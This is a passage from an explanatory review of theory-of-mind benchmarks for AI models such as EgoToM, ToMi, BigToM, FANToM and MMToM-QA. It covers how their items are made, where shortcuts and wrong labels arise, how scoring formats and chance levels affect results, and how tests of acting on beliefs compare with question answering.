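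The number of options is part of the reason, because EgoToM's goal questions have three and the others have four. But the gap remains if you rescale the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100. People then score about 85 for goals and 60 for beliefs on EgoToM, compared with 77 and 95 on MMToM-QA.

Most of the difference comes from the wrong answers. In EgoToM, a language model wrote the wrong beliefs and actions to fit the wearer's true goal. For example, if the wearer's goal is to sew a piece of cloth and she believes the thread is too thick for the needle's eye, the wrong beliefs might be that the needle is bent or that the cloth needs pinning first. A person sewing might think any of these, so the solver has to watch closely. The wrong goals only have to differ from the true one, so they might be to iron a shirt or pack a suitcase, which a glimpse of the needle would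 rule out.

MMToM-QA's belief questions, by contrast, offer two contrary options, that the object is in the container or that it isn't. In its goal questions, both options are ordinary household objects that the person would search for by walking around and opening things, so the solver has to use the details of the search to decide between them.

So neither set shows that goals are easier or harder than beliefs in general. Goals also vary in scope. "To sew a piece of cloth" describes several minutes of activity, while "to get the cupcake" explains one trip across a kitchen. A model can be good at recognising the activity but poor at working out what someone needs next, which is usually the more useful skill for an assistant.

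The human figures come from only four people, all employees who hadn't worked on the project, and cover 225 questions. Li and colleagues were surprised that these people did no better with 30 seconds of video than with five. Some changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing more, perhaps because the extra footage distracted them from the relevant moment.

### Minecraft, grids and short films

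SoMi-ToM, by Fan and colleagues, uses recordings of three AI-controlled characters who cooperate in Minecraft to make things such as boats and chests. In 15 of the 35 tasks, one character, Jane, secretly tries to delay the others. The benchmark has 1,225 questions with three options each. For 1,050 of them, the model takes the position of one character during the game and says what materials that character or another one has. The other 175 are about complete videos, with 35 on the group's final goal and 140 on who did what.

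On the first group, people scored 90% and the best model, GPT-4o reasoning step by step, scored 59.5%. On the complete videos, people scored 93.3% and GPT-4o scored 82.9%. Goals were the easiest part of the complete videos, and both people and Qwen2.5-VL got all of them right.

The first score measures state tracking with some arithmetic rather than belief, even though the questions are phrased in terms of belief ("What materials or tools do you believe Jack currently has?"). The researchers took the correct answers from the game's inventory, so a character with good reason to believe something false about Jack's supplies would be marked wrong. The errors are also consistent with state tracking. In one case, a character used four of 12 planks to make a crafting table, but models still counted 12.

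There are few goal questions, and a model might well infer the goal from the subtitles without understanding anything in the picture. The subtitles include the characters' conversation and messages from the game, such as confirmation that someone has made a wooden pickaxe. Jane's sabotage is the most interesting goal in the data, but none of the question types covers it.

*ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) uses still pictures of a grid on which up to four characters move around. Each character knows some of four facts, and they can hear one another only when they are close. For example, the characters might be cooks and the facts the ingredients of a dish. Nina knows about the bread and the salad, and a colleague mentions the tomato. The model must answer whether Nina heard this, which ingredient she thinks she is still missing, and whom she will approach next.

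The third answer follows from counting the facts she could learn from each colleague and the facts she could pass on. In this version of the puzzle, Omar knows about the meat and the bread, and Pia knows about the meat, the bread and the tomato.

| | Learn from Omar + tell Omar | Learn from Pia + tell Pia | Nina approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina heard about the tomato | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Omar |
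| Nina didn't hear | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Pia |

A model that misjudges whether Nina was close enough to hear will send her to the wrong person, even if the rest of its reasoning is correct. Its answer to the first question shows whether it made this mistake.

ToM-SSI has 6,000 questions in five tasks, some of which have characters who want to keep others from learning things. The main score counts a scene as correct only if all three answers are right. On this measure, people scored 73% to 85%, depending on the task, while the 2024 and 2025 models tested mostly scored below 30%. The prompt always states what the characters want, so the intention questions test planning from a stated goal, not goal inference.

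MOMENTS, the video set that covers all seven ATOMS categories, is the least like a laboratory test. Cuzzolin describes it as using short films, with long stretches of video and realistic social situations. Film has expressions, pauses and a plot, which grid-based tests cannot show. But film-makers want the audience to understand their characters, so they use dialogue and close-ups to give clues that people don't get in everyday life. *LF-VideoQA* (November 2026) also tests theory of mind with questions about long videos, and requires long-form answers.

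### Choosing the input

The form of input should contain the evidence for the answer. For beliefs about where things are or who has heard what, a short text is usually enough, as the human scores on MMToM-QA confirm. For inferred goals, video automatically preserves the route a person takes and the objects they ignore, which written summaries tend to leave out. Video can also preserve gaze. AGENT's characters look around before they set off, and a head-mounted camera points roughly where the wearer is facing.

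| What the tester wants to know | Suitable input | Benchmarks to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model keep track of who knows or believes what? | Text | FANToM, Hi-ToM |
| Can it infer a preference from movement, when everything is in view? | Video | BIB, AGENT |
| Can it tell what two characters want and whether they are friendly? | Video | PHASE |
| Can it infer the goal of someone who is searching? | Video and text | MMToM-QA |
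| Can it recognise helping and hindering when people have mistaken beliefs? | Video and text | MuMA-ToM |
| Can it follow what the wearer of a camera is doing? | Video | EgoToM |

The choice also depends on how the system will be used. A video score is of little use for evaluating a chatbot that will only read messages. MMToM-QA's combined text and video condition is a good test of reasoning, but it is easier than what a household robot would face, because the text supplies facts, such as what is in each cabinet, that the robot would have to find out for itself.

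The main drawback of video is that a wrong answer can have two causes. The model may have failed to see that a woman passed a wine glass, or it may have seen this and failed to draw the conclusion. The score is the same either way. The number of frames is the first thing to check, because eight frames from a minute of video can miss the crucial second. In EgoToM, a longer stretch of video helped models less than a longer written account did, partly because the same number of frames was spread over more time.

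A second check is to run the same items with a written version of the scene. ToM-SSI makes this easy because each picture has a matching grid of typed characters with the same information. GPT-4o did considerably better with the grid, especially on questions about who could hear whom, so much of its trouble was with reading the picture. Qwen2-VL 7B, however, did better with the picture on those questions. CoMMET's comparison of items with and without illustrations gave similarly mixed results.

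Text that accompanies a video brings the opposite risk, that the model can answer without using the video. Subtitles may name the goal, and a written summary of the action may contain the interpretation that the model is supposed to work out. If the score hardly drops when the benchmark is run with the subtitles or captions alone, the video contributes little and the score mainly measures performance on the text.

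Written accounts can also leave out information needed to answer a question. In one EgoToM item, the camera wearer reaches for scissors just before the question, but the last line of the narration doesn't mention it, so models given only the narration struggled. Some of the video clips give the answer away, because the narrators didn't time every action exactly and the clip shows the next action beginning. Li and colleagues think people noticed this more often than models did, which may have widened the gap between them on the action questions. Cutting the last second or so from each clip would show how much of the gap remains without these clues.

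## Judging how the items were made

The EgoToM clips that run a moment too long have a fault that comes from how the items were produced, not from the question. For any benchmark, it is worth finding out where the correct answers come from and whether a solver could reach them without the intended reasoning.

### Stories from a script

A script fills ToMi's templates with random names, rooms and objects. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints a story in which Amelia moves some jeans to a treasure chest while Hunter is in the hall. Sentences such as "Hunter loves the tomato" have no bearing on the question. The script can also work out the answers from its record of who was in the room at each move. This keeps the answers consistent, and new stories take almost no effort to produce. Lu and colleagues used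 Hi-ToM's script to generate 3,000 new questions.

But the stories are so alike that a model may learn their pattern instead of following the characters. The script's rules can also lead to a different answer from a reader's. In another ToMi story, Abigail goes from the porch to the hall, and Carter then moves a potato on the porch. Under the answer key, she is unaware of the move, but the text leaves unclear whether she can see the porch from the hall. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) criticise ToMi for such ambiguities and for making heavy demands on memory.

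### Searching for hard stories

ExploreToM, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues released in 2024, searches for stories that are hard for models. A language model proposes a setting with characters and objects. A search algorithm then tries sequences of actions and favours those that a chosen model tends to get wrong. Because the story is still a list of formal actions, a program can work out who believes what. A language model can then rewrite the list as natural prose.

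The method produces harder items than random filling does, though they are hardest for the model that guided the search. It doesn't guarantee balanced answers. Lu and colleagues found that the correct answer is "yes" for 22% of ExploreToM's questions and "no" for 4%, so a model that always answered "yes" would get about 85% of the yes-or-no questions right.

The rewriting can also lose important details. In one original story, Lucas secretly watches Brody move a typewriter. In the prose version, the move "didn't escape Lucas's watchful gaze", which doesn't make clear that he watched in secret. This could change the answer to a question about where Brody thinks Lucas will look.

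### Stories that people write

In 2023, Michal Kosinski tested language models on 40 short stories, 20 about misleading containers and 20 about objects moved while someone is away. In one story, a can in a fridge is labeled "tuna" but contains sardines. Jill reads the label and can't see inside, so she thinks the can contains tuna.

Whoever writes an item by hand also decides its correct answer. For a story as simple as Jill's, hardly anyone would disagree with that answer. But careful writing is slow, so hand-written sets are small, and their authors tend to stay close to the published tests they know.

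### Stories that a language model writes to a plan

BigToM combines a fixed plan with more varied writing. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 write one sentence for each part of a causal template, a plan that sets out how what people see leads to what they believe and do. One story goes like this:

- Desire: Mei, a pearl diver, wants a perfect pearl for her grandmother.
- Percept: she spots an oyster that looks right.
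- Belief: she believes it contains a pearl.
- Event: an octopus opens the oyster, which turns out to be empty.
- Awareness: Mei notices this, or she doesn't.
- Action: she looks for another oyster, or she dives for this one.

A program then assembles test items by leaving out some of each story's sentences. If the sentence about whether Mei noticed the octopus is included, the question can be about what she believes or what she will do. If only her action is given, the solver must infer her belief from it. Making 25 versions of each of 200 stories produces 5,000 items, including controls in which the event changes nothing that matters.

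A model might do better on stories it wrote itself. To check this, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 2 write 750 items, a smaller set than GPT-4's. GPT-4 scored about 86% on both sets, while Claude 2 scored 68% on its own and 71% on GPT-4's, so neither model benefited from having written the items.

The more serious weakness is that the answer depends on GPT-4 having written sentences that fit together. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the stories, and one judged that 92% followed the plan, the other 96%. The paper puts the rate of commonsense errors at about 3%. A later study, discussed below under wrong labels, found far more problems.

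### Simulators and real recordings

Jin and colleagues make MMToM-QA's household videos by sampling an apartment, a starting position and a goal, from which a planning program generates the character's actions. The character's goal is therefore known, and the simulator also records the character's beliefs at every step.

However, the correct answer is the one the evidence supports, which may not be the character's recorded goal. A second program, called an ideal observer, uses what the character could see and how the planner works to rule out goals and beliefs that don't fit the actions so far. Each question then offers one possibility that is still open and one that the program has ruled out. This is fair to the solver, for the same reason that NegotiationToM's questions cover only preferences the conversation has revealed.

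Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, noticed that simulated homes had objects where nobody would keep them, such as a remote control in a fridge, and replaced the names of objects and rooms with letters. Simulated people may also plan more rationally than real people, which would favour a system like BIP-ALM that assumes rational action. Jin and colleagues tested this by asking three people to steer the character towards assigned goals in two new apartments. BIP-ALM scored 68% on the new goal questions, compared with 73% on those in the main set. With only 60 new goal questions, the difference is about three answers, so the system did not depend much on the artificial planner.

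Real recordings, like those in EgoToM, avoid these oddities, but nobody assigned the goals, so either annotators judge them from the footage or the people filmed report them. Annotators may all make the same wrong guess, and people can misremember what they wanted or give a neater account of it. Filming people at home is also expensive and intrusive, which is one reason Jin and colleagues used a simulator. Assigning goals to real people, as they did for their extra test, is a good compromise because the behaviour is human and the goal is known.

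### Why goal questions cost more to make

The methods differ more in how they establish a goal than in how they establish a belief.

| Method | Source of a belief answer | Source of a goal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Script or search (ToMi, ExploreToM) | A record of who witnessed each move | None, since the questions don't ask for one |
| Hand-written story (Kosinski's tasks) | The author's judgement | The author's judgement, if the item asks for a goal |
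| Language model with a plan (BigToM) | The sentence about what the character noticed | The story states it |
| Simulator (MMToM-QA) | The ideal observer | The ideal observer, checked against a goal the simulator set |
| Real recording (EgoToM) | Annotators or the person's own report | Annotators, the person's own report or an assigned goal |

What a person witnessed is often enough to determine what they believe. Changing "Mei notices the octopus" to "Mei doesn't notice the octopus" reverses the correct answer about her belief while the rest of the story stays the same, and edits like this turn 200 stories into thousands of items.

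A goal question also needs a plausible rival goal and actions that show which of the two the character has. GPT-4 wrote a desire question for every BigToM story, but none of the 25 versions uses it, and some of these questions don't meet those requirements. Mei's question is whether she wants to collect this oyster or find another, which depends only on whether she noticed that it was empty. In a demonstration story about a farmer called Amara, the question is whether she wants to water her crops with a working irrigation system or a broken one, which can be answered without reading the story.

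Mei's story could become a proper goal question. The text would leave out what she wants, say that she sees the octopus expose an empty oyster, and then have her dive for that oyster anyway. The question would be whether she wants a pearl or a shell. Most people would expect a pearl diver to want a pearl, but diving for an empty oyster suggests she wants the shell. A writer would have to think of the shell, change what Mei does and check that readers draw the intended conclusion. With a simulator, the extra work is mostly in building the planner and the ideal observer, and producing more goal questions after that takes little effort.

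### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer without the reasoning the item is supposed to test. Evaluators can check for a shortcut by altering the item so that the shortcut leads to a wrong answer.

Kosinski took the models' success on his tasks as a sign that theory of mind may have emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman replied in the same month with small changes to the tasks, such as making the container transparent, and GPT-3 failed the changed versions. Natalie Shapira and colleagues then built Adv-CSFB, a larger set based on the same principle, and even GPT-4 did badly on it in 2023. In one item, Mark reads the "orange juice" label on a transparent bottle full of beer. He can see the beer, so he should believe that the bottle contains beer.

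Gandhi and colleagues dispute what these failures show. GPT-4 answered correctly when they added a sentence saying that the character can see through the bottle. They conclude that it had misunderstood what people can see through transparent objects, but had reasoned correctly from what people see to what they believe. This helps locate the error but doesn't restore the original claim. A model that has to be told that Mark can see through glass is still poor at working out what Mark knows, and ATOMS includes percepts in theory of mind.

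A better objection to Ullman's altered tasks is that some may be confusing as well as difficult. When 200 people rated test items for clarity and coherence, Ullman's nine averaged 3.8 and a sample of Kosinski's averaged 4.4.

Another check is to see how much training improves a model's score. Lu and colleagues trained small models on 3,200 questions with correct answers but no worked reasoning. A model with half a billion parameters rose from 30% to 81% on Hi-ToM, above GPT-4o's 69%. It also scored 88% on fourth-order questions, although its Hi-ToM-style training questions had stopped at third order. Lu and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks may be solvable by rules that fit how the stories are built. This is plausible, since a mechanical rule can solve simple Hi-ToM-style stories. But using a rule that works on new stories isn't necessarily cheating, because these questions require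 keeping track of who was present.

True-belief items revealed GPT-4o's bias on GridToM, and they can also reveal bias in reasoning models. Kim and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, on a version of ToMi with more varied wording.

| Reasoning effort | False-belief items correct (%) | True-belief items correct (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
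| Medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| High | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

With more reasoning, the model was more likely to answer as if the character were mistaken, and its overall accuracy didn't improve. The larger o1 also did much better on false beliefs than on true ones, but its true-belief score rose from 37% to 49% with more reasoning.

### Leakage and the January 2026 retest

Leakage means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The Sally-Anne story is in many textbooks, and Ullman's altered tasks have been freely available since 2023, so a model could now answer either from memory. To check for leakage, researchers can write new items on the same principles.

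In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote eight new stories based on Ullman's changes, each with two questions, and reported scores for seven of them. A correct and well-reasoned answer earned full marks, and a near miss earned half. The table gives the percentage of marks each model earned.

| What the story changes | Claude, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
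|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box is transparent | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| The character can't read the sign | 100 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| A friend has told him what is in the box | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| He wrote the misleading label himself | 100 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| The object moves from one transparent container to another | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The object is on the furniture, not in it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
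| Someone phones to say he will move the object | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On five of the seven changes, these models mostly succeed where GPT-3 failed. Claude scored 100% on those five with reasoning and 70% without it. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. The evidence fits this conclusion, but it comes from a few questions and from models available in 2025.

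The two changes that almost every model failed need a closer look. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes back and enters the room, but he "doesn't know what happened" while he was away. Asked where Adu will look for the flower, every model said on the chest. The expected answer is on the suitcase, because he will see the flower there as soon as he walks in. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the task requires picturing the scene.

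They may be right, but the question is also unclear about timing. At the door, Adu still expects the flower to be on the chest, and a moment later he sees that it isn't. The study compares only models, so it doesn't show how many people would give the expected answer. Some other scores may reflect the wording of the questions. One question asks whether it is true that Jake "is delighted to find" a box, and DeepSeek R1 took this as a fact from the story.

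De Haan and colleagues printed their stories in full, so others can check them, but later models may have trained on them. Anyone who repeats the test will need to write new stories.

### Wrong labels

A label is wrong if the story doesn't support the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. In one BigToM story, Azola has ordered a book. The wind blows the package off her doorstep, and a neighbour replaces it with one containing a scarf. Then "Azola retrieves the original package with the book." The question is whether she believes that the package contains the book or a scarf. The official answer is the scarf, presumably because the question refers to the package on the doorstep. But many readers will think of the package she has just retrieved, which contains the book.

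To check the items, several people answer each one without seeing the official answer. Kim and colleagues did this for 600 BigToM items, with 510 participants and an average of 13 ratings per item. Agreement depended heavily on the question type.

| Question type | Average agreement, false belief (%) | Average agreement, true belief (%) |
|---|---|---|
| What does the character believe, given what they noticed? | 94 | 78 |
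| What will the character do? | 69 | 90 |
| What does the character believe, given what they did? | 79 | 68 |

They kept only the 249 of 600 items with more than 90% agreement, which, with 13 ratings, allows one person to disagree. Among the rejected items, they often found incoherent stories or debatable answers. But filtering by agreement also removes hard questions that have a right answer, so the 351 rejected labels were not necessarily all wrong. The corrected set is cleaner, but GPT-4o scored 98% on it, so it is too easy to be useful for comparing strong models.

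Wrong labels also make a high score harder to interpret. If 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a solver who understands every story will score about 90%. A model that scores 97% has probably seen the labels or learned to repeat the makers' mistakes.

Pictures need to be checked as carefully as text. For *CoMMET*, Gemini wrote new stories from one example of each kind and then illustrated them. Three experts reviewed everything and found only one story in the wrong category, though some gave away too much of the answer. The pictures were much worse, and the reviewers had to revise about 567 of the 844 (two in three). Without such a review, a benchmark that used generated images would probably contain many that contradict their stories.

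Many papers don't publish figures like these, but a reader can draw 20 items at random, answer them before looking at the official answers, and examine every disagreement. If one label in ten is wrong, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one wrong label.

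## Choosing how answers are scored

Even when every label is right, a model's score depends on the form its answer has to take. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, asked about a single piece of information in six ways. In their example, Kailey leaves a conversation to get coffee, and while she is away the others learn that Linda has a golden retriever. The questions are roughly these:

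- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (free text)
- Does Kailey believe it is a golden retriever, or does she not know? (two options)
- Who could correctly say what breed Linda's dog is? (a list of names)
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? (a list of names)
- Could David correctly say what breed it is? (yes or no, for each character)
- Does David know that Linda has a golden retriever? (yes or no, for each character)

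Anyone who knows who heard the remark can answer all six questions. Yet the models of 2023 did much better on the two-option question than on the lists, partly because it is easier to guess. A random guess is right half the time on the two-option question, but four characters allow 16 possible lists, and only the exact list earns credit.

### Multiple choice and chance level

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, and in questions about goals, the options define which goals the model should compare. But this format can't show whether the model would have thought of the right goal by itself, as a household assistant would have to.

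With two options, chance level is 50%, but a guesser won't score exactly 50% on a short test. In 95% of cases the score will fall within this distance of chance:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance level as a fraction and $n$ is the number of items. MMToM-QA has 75 questions of each goal type, which gives a margin of about 11 points, and 300 goal questions in all, which gives a margin of about 6 points. Guessing could easily produce a score of 58% on one goal type, but probably not on all 300 questions.

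The margin also applies below chance, so GPT-4's two right answers out of 75 pointed to a consistent wrong rule rather than bad luck. Reversing every answer would have given a score of 97%. An average can hide such a rule. GPT-4o's scores on GridToM's false-belief and true-belief questions are nearly opposite, but they average 53%, which looks like guessing.

A right answer also reveals little about how the model reached it. Lu and colleagues trained small models by rewarding correct answers in a required format. One model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 41% to 79% accuracy on Hi-ToM, while its responses became 88% shorter and lost most of their reasoning.

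Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model translated each story into formal actions, and a program carried them out and recorded the results. With that record, GPT-4o's score on MMToM-QA's goal questions rose from 43.5% to 85.7%, so poor state tracking probably caused many of its errors. But the record includes what each character has seen or heard, so the program also did some of the work that theory of mind requires. Some errors remained even with a correct record. In one story, Karen saw chips in the microwave and left them there, but the model still answered that she was looking for chips.

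### Blanks, free text and judge models

A fill-in-the-blank item, such as "Emma will look for the lettuce in the ___", makes guessing much harder. A program can mark it by searching for the expected word, which works well for places, though a simple search for "drawer" would wrongly accept "in the basket, not the drawer". Goals are harder to mark this way, because "She is trying to get a ___" could reasonably end with "cupcake", "cake" or "snack".

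Free text comes closest to how people use chatbots, but a person or a program has to judge it. Kim and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checked whether it was closer to "Kailey does not know the breed" or to "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever". Nonsense, such as a character's name repeated over and over, could be rated closer to the right answer, so they also measured how many words each answer shared with the right one. Since the embedding test has only two outcomes, its chance level is still 50%, and many models scored around that or lower.

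A judge model, a language model that marks the answers, can mark an answer correct even when its wording is unfamiliar. *CoMMET* uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose marks agreed closely with human experts' marks. The marking scheme can also allow more than one right answer. For the story about Sam, who always wants the snack the tested model didn't pick, the judge accepts either "apple, then chocolate" or "chocolate, then apple".

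Judges reward answers that resemble the reference answer, so a reasonable goal missing from the reference may get no credit. Scores also depend on the judge, and OmniToM's changed when it replaced GPT-5 with Llama. CoMMET used one Gemini model to write the stories and another to mark the answers, and a third was among the models it tested. A second judge from a different company would be a sensible check for bias, though the overlap isn't evidence of it.

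### Probabilities over candidate goals

When two goals are equally likely beforehand and the actions fit both equally well, as in Lena's walk to the microwave with the cupcake and the salmon, the best answer is 50% for each. A test that scores probabilities can include this scene, but a multiple-choice test would have to leave it out or reward a lucky guess.

One common rule is the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts. With two options, its simplest form is the square of the probability the model gave the wrong one, so lower scores are better. The table compares a cautious model with one that is always 95% sure of the cupcake.

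| | She wants the cupcake | She wants the salmon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% cupcake, 50% salmon | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% cupcake, 5% salmon | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.45 |

The overconfident model gets the better score whenever she wants the cupcake, but does much worse on average. Counting right answers would not distinguish the two models, because each would be right about half the time if it had to choose. In the goal-recognition study, a model could also raise its score by naming more goals. The Brier score avoids this flaw because spreading probability over many goals leaves less for the true one.

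If nobody knows the true goal, testers can compare a model's probabilities with people's average ratings, as Baker and colleagues did with the food trucks. A model then scores higher when it matches people's uncertainty, but also when it matches their mistakes.

Testers can calculate the probabilities from the model's output, if its developer allows this, or ask the model to state them. Asking adds a second task, and *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that such extra demands lower scores, most of all for smaller models. A small model might understand the scene but be poor at expressing its confidence as a number.

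For goal questions, the choice of format depends mostly on how clear the evidence is.

| Format | When it suits a goal question |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The actions clearly favour one option |
| Fill in the blank | The goal is a single object with one usual name |
| Free text with a judge | The model should think of the goal itself, and the marking guide covers all reasonable answers |
| Probabilities | Several goals remain plausible, or the evidence builds up as the scene unfolds |

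### Credit only when every answer is right

Any of these formats can use the all-or-nothing rule that *CoMMET* applies to its stories. If a model answers each of four linked questions correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four right about 66% of the time, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. That figure rises to 90% if its errors always fall on the same stories and drops to 60% if no story has more than one error.

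FANToM's "All" score gives credit only when a model correctly answers every question type it covers about the same piece of information. It covers five of the six question types and leaves out free text, which a stricter version called "All*" includes. GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, scored 26.6% on "All" in June 2023 and 14.8% that October, while humans scored 87.5%. Kim and colleagues call it "illusory" theory of mind when a model gets one question right but fails another that needs the same reasoning.

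However, a low All score doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is incoherent. A typical set requires about 12 answers if each character's yes-or-no questions are counted separately. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get every answer right in only 28% of such sets. By the benchmark's separate and more direct measure of consistency, GPT-4's answers about what a given character knew agreed with one another 73% of the time in June.

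The human All score of 87.5% means that students got 28 of 32 sets right. They also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which gave them fewer chances to make a mistake. Yi and colleagues mistake this score for an average per question and compare it with their own system's average of 80%. People's average per question must be at least as high as their All score, so the system is probably further behind them than the comparison suggests.

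All-or-nothing scoring is useful when a goal depends on beliefs that have their own questions. A model that answers "salmon" but also answers that the woman never saw the cupcake has given the right goal for the wrong reason, and it would get no credit. But one debatable label makes the whole set unreliable. If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect solver will pass only about two-thirds of four-question sets.

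### Answering questions and acting on the answers

A model could pass all of these tests without using what it knows about other people when it acts. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues call most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" for this reason in *Position* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They define literal theory of mind as the ability to predict others' behaviour, and functional theory of mind as the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to what they do. People usually act on their predictions, so psychologists can test literal theory of mind and assume the functional kind. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't make the same assumption about language models.

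They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player loses by not playing as well as possible:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the player's reward in round $t$, $r_t^{*}$ is the reward from the best response to this partner, and $T$ is the number of rounds. In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play would average 1 point per round less than winning every time.

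| Model | Opponent's moves predicted correctly (%) | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 63.7 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

LLaMA-2 predicted its opponent's moves accurately but played about as badly as if it had chosen at random. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played almost perfectly despite predicting poorly. LLaMA-3 70B lost 0.24 points per round even when the researchers told it the opponent's next move, while a simple learning program without that information lost only 0.08.

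The experiment shows convincingly that a model can predict its opponent's moves without acting on those predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the "knowing-doing gap". The experiment shows less about understanding minds, because an opponent that always plays rock has no beliefs or goals worth inferring. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. Mixtral predicted well when it only had to continue the record of moves, but its accuracy fell to 60% when it had to answer a question instead.

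"Broken" is also too strong a word for tests of systems that only give advice or information. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind may be enough when a person makes the decisions, but they say a recommended action would often be useful even then.

The best argument for question answering is that it isolates the ability being tested. An agent in a simulated house can fail because it misread a person, planned badly or ran out of time. With questions about a story, a tester can change one sentence with little effort and see whether the answer changes as it should. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn that complicated test items can end up measuring general reasoning instead of theory of mind.

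The right action doesn't prove that a system understands, either. In the mirror test, an animal or child sees a mark on its own face in a mirror and passes by reaching for it. Hu and colleagues imagine a robot with a rule to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot, which would pass the test without recognising itself.

Some benchmarks therefore test both. *DialToM* (2026) has one set of tasks about the mental states behind a conversation and another about what follows from them. Forecasting how a conversation will go would still count as literal theory of mind under Riemer and colleagues' definition, because the model isn't choosing an action of its own. Three other tests from 2026 do require the model to act.

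### Planning what others will believe

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne test. The model has to make a character hold a particular belief instead of working out what she believes. For example, Olivia should end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception.

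The test has 120 sets of target beliefs, each in five settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks. GPT-5 completed 80% of the 440 tasks that involve false beliefs, compared with about 55% for people and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next-best model. The 40 human participants had all passed two practice tasks. They used a click-and-drag display because people in a pilot did unexpectedly badly with text alone. GPT-5 beat paid volunteers at an unfamiliar puzzle, but this doesn't show that it is better than people at managing beliefs in everyday life.

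Each task also had a question-answering version. The model read a story that produced the same beliefs and passed only if it answered every question about the story correctly. If the questions measured the ability needed for planning, a model that failed them should usually have failed to plan as well.

| Model | Plans completed where it passed the questions | Plans completed where it failed them |
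|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 276 of 338 (82%) | 74 of 102 (73%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 of 355 (52%) | 26 of 85 (31%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 of 356 (38%) | 26 of 84 (31%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 of 370 (36%) | 16 of 70 (23%) |

Failing the questions predicted a failed plan fairly well for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but barely for GPT-5. Slater and colleagues suggest that training as an agent may have made planning tasks like this one easier for GPT-5. Another possible reason is that a planner can choose a simple route to the target beliefs, while a reader has to follow whatever story the test provides. The all-or-nothing rule may also have contributed, since one careless answer was enough to fail the questions.

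The model doesn't have to infer anyone's goal. The prompt lists the beliefs to produce, and the characters go wherever the model sends them.

### Working together with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) puts AI agents, usually two or three, in a simulated house. Each has private information, can't enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. One agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. The functional score depends on whether everything is in the right state at the end. Each agent also answers questions about what the others know, which gives a literal score for the same tasks.

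Each model attempted every task three times. On the harder half of the benchmark, none of the seven models completed a single task in all three runs, although they answered an average of 45% of the belief questions correctly. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the zero requires three successes and the 45% is an average over single runs. The gap is smaller but still large when tasks and questions are scored the same way. On single runs, the models completed about 5% of the tasks and answered 45% of the questions correctly. When all three runs must be correct, the figures are 0% and about 16%.

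The way the researchers made the hard tasks may explain part of it. They gave the task-writing program example tasks, 90% of which leading models had failed to complete. This favours tasks that are hard to carry out, but not necessarily ones with hard questions. In the standard half, where models had failed 80% of the examples, Gemini Flash did better at acting (42.5%) than at answering (27.5%), and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. Small differences between models mean little, because the published error margins are consistent with 40 tasks in each half, not the 150 that the paper gives.

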